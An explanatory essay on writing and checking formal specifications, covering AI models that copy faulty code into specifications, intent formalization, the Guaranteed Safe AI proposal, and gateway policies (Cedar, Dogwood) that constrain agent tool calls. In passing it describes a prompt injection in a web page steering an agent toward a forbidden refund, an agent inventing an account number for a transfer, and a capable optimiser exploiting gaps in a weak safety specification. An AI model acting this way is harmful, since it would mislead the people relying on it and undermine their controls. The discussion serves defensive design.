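Programs written separately from one requirement are a favourable case for catching errors, because no programmer sees another's mistakes. Someone who derives a specification from a system is exposed to that system's mistakes. In the study that includes the rhombus example, Wang and colleagues tested whether seeing the mistakes leads the writer to repeat them.

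They collected 1,403 C programs that people had submitted for 500 contest problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three AI models received the written requirement together with a program, and had to write a specification against which a verifier could check the program. For the faulty programs, nobody told the models that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. These are the combined results of the three models on the faulty programs:

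| Specification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement, so the program fails | 676 | 25% |
| *Misled*: follows the faulty program, which passes | 111 | 4% |
| *Weak*: requires too little, so the program passes | 74 | 3% |
| Wrong, though the program fails | 368 | 14% |
| Valid, but not reliably classifiable | 501 | 18% |
| Not valid in the specification language | 979 | 36% |

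The models produced about six times as many faithful specifications as misled ones, but the table probably understates how often they copied the program's errors. The specifications in the "wrong" row accepted most of the program's wrong answers in tests, so some of them may also describe the faulty behaviour, in a form that the verifier couldn't prove.

The division between misled and weak specifications is also uncertain. The researchers made it automatically, by running the faulty program while checking the specification's conditions. Those checks should rarely fail once the verifier has proved that the program meets the specification, whether the specification is misled or weak. But people who classified a sample of 150 by hand also found more misled specifications (48) than weak ones (27).

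The study's main weakness is that no group of models wrote specifications for the faulty programs without seeing the code, so it can't show how many errors came from seeing the code. In the closest variant, the model worked out the conditions from the requirement alone before it saw the code. This barely raised the number of faithful specifications, from 676 to 680. Letting the models revise their specifications after feedback from the verifier raised it to 799, but for the strongest model the number fell slightly during revision. Wang and colleagues think this feedback can push a model towards specifications that match the faulty code.

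Research on tests is a better comparison, since a test is a specification for a single input. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written tests detected 25 per cent of faults, falling to about 14 per cent when the models worked from faulty code. In a small study of ten real bugs, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), models wrote checks from a requirement without access to the code, and the checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. Seeing faulty code thus seems to make a writer less likely to catch its errors, though some are still caught.

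### What a derived specification can reveal

A specification drawn from code can catch a slip if the writer states the code's purpose instead of translating each line. In the library example, a line-by-line translation would repeat the slip by allowing lending whenever loans ≤ 5. The invariant that a member never has more than five loans exposes it. The writer could even learn the limit from the code, perhaps from a constant called MAX_LOANS, because the name is evidence of what the programmer meant.

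The case for derived specifications is strongest when the errors are inconsistencies in a design. Tim Rath, who modelled his own design for DynamoDB, already knew that losing data was unacceptable. He needed a tool to try combinations of events that nobody had imagined. An independent author might well have overlooked the same combinations, just as students at two universities overlooked the same angle.

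A specification that only restates a system can repeat its misunderstandings. Nothing in the library's code suggests that reserved books should count, so a careful specification of that code will leave them out too, and the proof will succeed. A derived specification can still help someone who knows what the library needs. A model checker could produce a run in which a member has five books on loan and three more reserved, and a librarian would see the problem immediately. Joshua Rowe supplied the same kind of independent knowledge for the Cosmos DB specification.

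Whether a specification drawn from a system catches that system's errors also depends on what people do when the two disagree. The seL4 team was willing to change either one. AWS's rule for its policy language was to correct only the specification, so comparing it with the old engine could not expose an error in the engine.

Tools that generate tests from code often follow the same rule, keeping a test only if the current code passes it, even though no one has decided that the code is right. Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects and had an AI model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8 and 17 per cent of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and between 2.4 and 4.8 per cent revealed the fault. The researchers kept the tests that revealed the fault in order to count them, but a tool following the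 usual rule would have discarded them all.

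## What the record implies for AI

The seL4 team spent far longer on its proofs than on its top-level specification. AI models are changing that balance, because they now write both code and machine-checked proofs. For example, an AI system regenerated IronFleet's lock service and proved it correct.

That system started from a specification that people had already written. Someone who asks an AI system for new software usually has only a few sentences of English describing it. As proofs take less effort to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work.

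A separate question is whether anyone could write a top-level specification for a trained AI model, as the seL4 team did for a kernel.

### Finding out what the user meant

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to show the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. An AI model can pick either reading, write the program and prove it correct for that reading.

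Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, argues that turning users' requests into formal specifications is now the main obstacle to reliable software. Verification tools need a specification to check code against, and only the user can ultimately judge whether a generated one is right. He proposes testing whether each specification accepts answers known to be correct and rejects altered ones.

In one case, an AI model wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list always satisfied it. Across the evaluation, the automated tests exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

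Another of his group's tools, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input that gives different results, and asks the user which result is right. If the program should find the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], for example, a user who rejects [2, 2] has specified that repeats don't count. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder.

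This gain is large, but it was measured on small programming exercises. The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing. When Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the missile-interceptor task, many of the agents made the same mistake about circles, and comparing those programs would not have revealed it.

Lahiri points out that most programmers change existing software, so their intent includes everything that should stay the same. Nobody may ever have written that down. His group's most complete success, a system that produced verified parsers for 20 network formats, started from published standards, as CompCert did and seL4 did not.

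### Specifications that pass the checks

A proof assistant can confirm that a specification is well formed, but not that it says what was intended. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much more an evaluation needs. They had one model, GPT-5.6, write specifications for 350 Lean tasks from the VERINA and CLEVER benchmarks in four set-ups. On the 189 VERINA tasks, 85 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the set-up, produced a specification that passed Lean's type checker.

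The study also tested the VERINA specifications on examples with known right and wrong answers. Of 756 attempts, only 185 passed. Another 469 were recorded as failures, but the error logs show that 357 of these came with errors in the testing software and the other 112 were inconclusive. The remaining 102 attempts had no usable result. These results don't show how often GPT-5.6 misstated a requirement, but they do show that a high type-checking rate establishes little.

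Nair and colleagues wrote some faulty specifications themselves to see which tests would detect the faults. The requirement was to return an integer y larger than the input x. One specification had the right output condition, y > x, but no input could satisfy its input condition, so any program would meet it. It still accepted all six correct outputs and rejected all six wrong ones. Testing the input condition separately exposed the fault.

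A benchmark's own answers can also be wrong. For the area of a triangle with base a and height h, CLEVER's reference specification has the form

a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h))

The reference specification was probably meant to cover two cases, but its first condition governs everything after it, so the formula requires nothing when the base isn't zero. It allows a triangle with base 2 and height 3 to have an area of 999. GPT-5.6's specification correctly required ah/2 for non-negative inputs, so grading it by agreement with the reference would penalize the better specification.

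### Which safeguards survive

If a model drafts the specification, code and proof in one session, model checkers, vacuity checks and DafnyCert's certificates of looseness work as well as before, since they don't depend on who wrote the text. They also take people less effort to use, because a model can do much of the preparation.

Safeguards that rely on two separate descriptions are weakened more when the same AI model writes both. A reference model helps only where it differs from the code, and Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same AI model tend to fail together. Likewise, an AI model that misunderstands who may read a file can write that misunderstanding into both the specification and the security theorem meant to test it. It is therefore better for a different AI model or a person to write the theorem from the requirement, without seeing the code, because AI models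 that see faulty code sometimes copy its faults.

Evidence from outside the project keeps its value best when an AI does the work. AWS's comparison of its two policy engines on customers' real requests would have been just as informative if an AI had written the new engine. A prototype is also still useful, and AI makes it much quicker to build, but people have to try making something with the prototype, as the developers of higher-level software did with seL4's.

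Some of the benefits of writing specifications came from people doing the work slowly. seL4's teams discovered security problems while discussing why an invariant should hold. Newcombe and colleagues valued precise designs partly because writing one forces the author to "think more clearly". If a model delivers a finished specification overnight, nobody has to do that thinking. People also can't count on the specification being written with the care that led IronRSL's developers to handle duplicate requests.

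The natural reviewer of a specification is whoever knows what the software is for, and that person may be unable to read Lean. They can instead judge concrete cases, as in TiCoder, or an independent translation back into English, as in claimcheck. Neither helps much if the model produces specifications faster than the reviewer can consider them. A short specification therefore matters more when a model writes it than it did for IronFleet, whose developers wrote their own.

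### Four conditions that earlier projects enjoyed

Writing a specification for an AI system itself is a different task, because a trained model acting in the world mostly lacks four advantages that kernels and databases had.

The builders of these verified systems could change a particular behaviour. When CertiKOS's process numbers leaked information, the team replaced the numbering rule. AWS was less free to change its policy engine, but it could correct the specification exactly, down to the milliseconds. An AI model's developers can retrain it, but they have no equivalent rule to replace, and training away one behaviour may alter others.

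The interface was also discrete. A program makes a system call with arguments and receives a result. A chatbot's output is also discrete, and a specification could forbid particular strings of text. But people mainly care about what happens after somebody reads the text. For example, whether medical advice does harm depends on the patient.

The specification was often much smaller than the code, as with ShardStore's reference models. A rule such as "never injure anyone" is shorter still, but it leaves out the difficult part, a definition of "injure." In IronFleet, describing the network and operating system took about five times as many lines as the two high-level specifications, which hints at what such a definition involves. A household robot would need a similar description of homes and the people in them.

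In these projects, someone could say what the system was meant to do, as Joshua Rowe did for Cosmos DB. But no engineer has comparable authority over what counts as harm, and reasonable people disagree about particular cases.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should nevertheless aim for formal guarantees. Their proposal has three parts:

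- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

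The proposal addresses the first of the four difficulties well. The verifier can examine each output, rather than the model that produced it, and reject any output without a proof. Developers then don't have to understand or repair the model, but they do have to deal with the rejected outputs, however many there are.

Specifications can also apply to a whole system. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so a self-driving car's image recognition has no full specification. A specification can still require the car to keep a certain distance from other objects.

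Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. It can also include its own chance of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in reality with probability at least

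(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of error, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance that all of them are free of error. Raising that to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and somebody has to justify that rate with evidence.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, with no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. Specifications for limited properties, which people can write by hand today, are at level 3. The paper acknowledges that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well until a capable system starts optimising against it, as Goodhart's law predicts. This makes a weak specification more dangerous than it was for IronRSL, because a strong optimiser may find the gap and use it.

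The specifications proposed for AI systems vary widely in how close they are to a formula. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification can require both versions to behave the same, so any disagreement about correct behaviour can be resolved by running the C program, as it was with AWS's old policy engine. For a medical assistant, the proposed specification is that it should "precisely diagnose diseases", a goal that somebody would still have to formalise.

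### The case against

Formal proofs are about symbols, not the physical dangers AI poses. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped it land on Mars in 2021. The tool covered faults in the program, but not the landing itself or hardware faults such as a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of it.

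Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it can never produce anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise says that this kind of proposal requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports building verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

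A reader of Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their examples include DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This requires only a list of forbidden sequences and a way to compare orders with it, not simulated bodies.

The reply is fair, and it makes the proposal feasible by weakening the specification. A machine that blocks everything on the list could still make a new, unlisted virus. The narrower guarantee seems well worth having, since known pathogens are dangerous, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the machine cannot make anything harmful.

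Dickson also asks how a customer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A customer using a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues want tamper-resistant hardware that proves what it is running. Under Common Criteria, evaluators already address a simpler version of the problem by examining how the developer protects products during delivery.

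Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification until it was far beyond human experts. Since 2024, AI has produced proofs quickly. This is weaker evidence about modelling, because mathematical problems are already stated exactly, while there is no exact description of a human body to start from.

The British research agency ARIA funded an attempt to put the proposal into practice, with Dalrymple as programme director. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical tools instead, because general AI models were improving so fast. ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarding AI, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

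ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out a new plan to build tools that many AI agents can use to produce formally verified products, and ARIA now emphasises cybersecurity. The agency says it still believes in the original vision, but the work has moved towards software, where builders can change the code and can usually specify what they want it to do.

### Rules for an agent's tools

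An AI agent affects the world mostly by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send a payment or look up a customer. Each call has a name and a list of arguments, so formal rules can govern the calls even if nobody can specify the model that makes them. Marc Brooker, who helped introduce TLA+ at Amazon, argues for this approach in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026). He says the controls must sit outside the agent because the flexibility that makes agents useful also makes their reasoning hard to constrain.

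Amazon's version became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against policies written in Cedar, which denies any call that no policy permits. If a malicious instruction hidden in a web page causes the model to attempt a forbidden refund, the gateway will still block it.

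This arrangement meets all four conditions. The owner can edit a policy, the calls are discrete, a policy takes a few lines, and a shop manager can say how large a refund should be. But the guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway, so the agent must have no other way to act, and the tools must not have unexpected side effects. It also doesn't cover what agents say, so an agent that obeys every rule about refunds can still give a customer false information about them.

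Amazon lets customers describe their rules in English. A model translates them into Cedar, and a solver then looks for logical mistakes. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a policy requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once, so it can never apply. In another, a policy permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it applies to every order. The solver can also compare two versions of a policy and report when the new one permits more.

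These checks can't compare a policy with what its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an accidental demonstration. The requirement in English limits refunds to "$500 or less", and the Cedar policy below it says

amount < 500

so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy is neither contradictory nor always true, and a solver has no reason to object. The mistake is small and errs on the safe side, but it got into the manual.

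A correct policy can also be applied to wrong data. AWS explains that a customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the arguments of a tool call. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old and takes the order date from those arguments. If the model supplies the wrong date, the gateway will still apply the rule correctly to that date, and only the refund tool itself could detect the error.

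### Rules about sequences

Brooker's example of a useful rule is that a refund may not exceed the purchase price and each order gets only one refund. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't count earlier refunds. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes similar cases, in which each call would pass if checked alone. In one, an agent looks up an account number, then invents a different one and transfers money to the wrong person.

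In the summer of 2026 Amazon therefore released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about past events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts a trap that Amazon itself points out. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and it requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment:

1. If the policy adds up *responses*, it finds no completed transfers, so the total is zero and it allows all three.
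2. If it adds up *requests*, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and it refuses the third.

The two policies differ by one word. An AWS engineer might once have found such a fault with a TLA+ model, but Cedar's solver can't analyse conditions about the past, so it can't check policies that use them, even though these are probably harder to get right. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer tool that uses a model to write such policies from English documents.

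An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* contains a smaller version of the gap that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronRSL. An agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. The rule doesn't limit each approval to one sale, so an agent that sells 100 shares and then sells another 100 by mistake has obeyed it both times. The author may intend a second rule to limit the number of sales, but a reader who sees "requires approval" could easily assume that each approval covers only one sale.

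Dogwood's counts cover only a single session, whose identifier the caller supplies, and they restart from zero in a new session. Dogwood also can't yet express that something must eventually happen, so an agent that never pays a refund satisfies every rule about refunds, just as a store that never replies passed the simplest refinement test. InfoQ lists such liveness rules among the planned additions.

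Customers can test a policy before enforcing it by using a log-only mode, in which AWS records what the policy would have decided without affecting the agent. This resembles AWS's shadow testing of its own engine. Someone who reads the log may notice that the policy would have refused refunds of exactly $500. But three simultaneous transfers may not occur during the trial, so the log may not show how the policy handles them.
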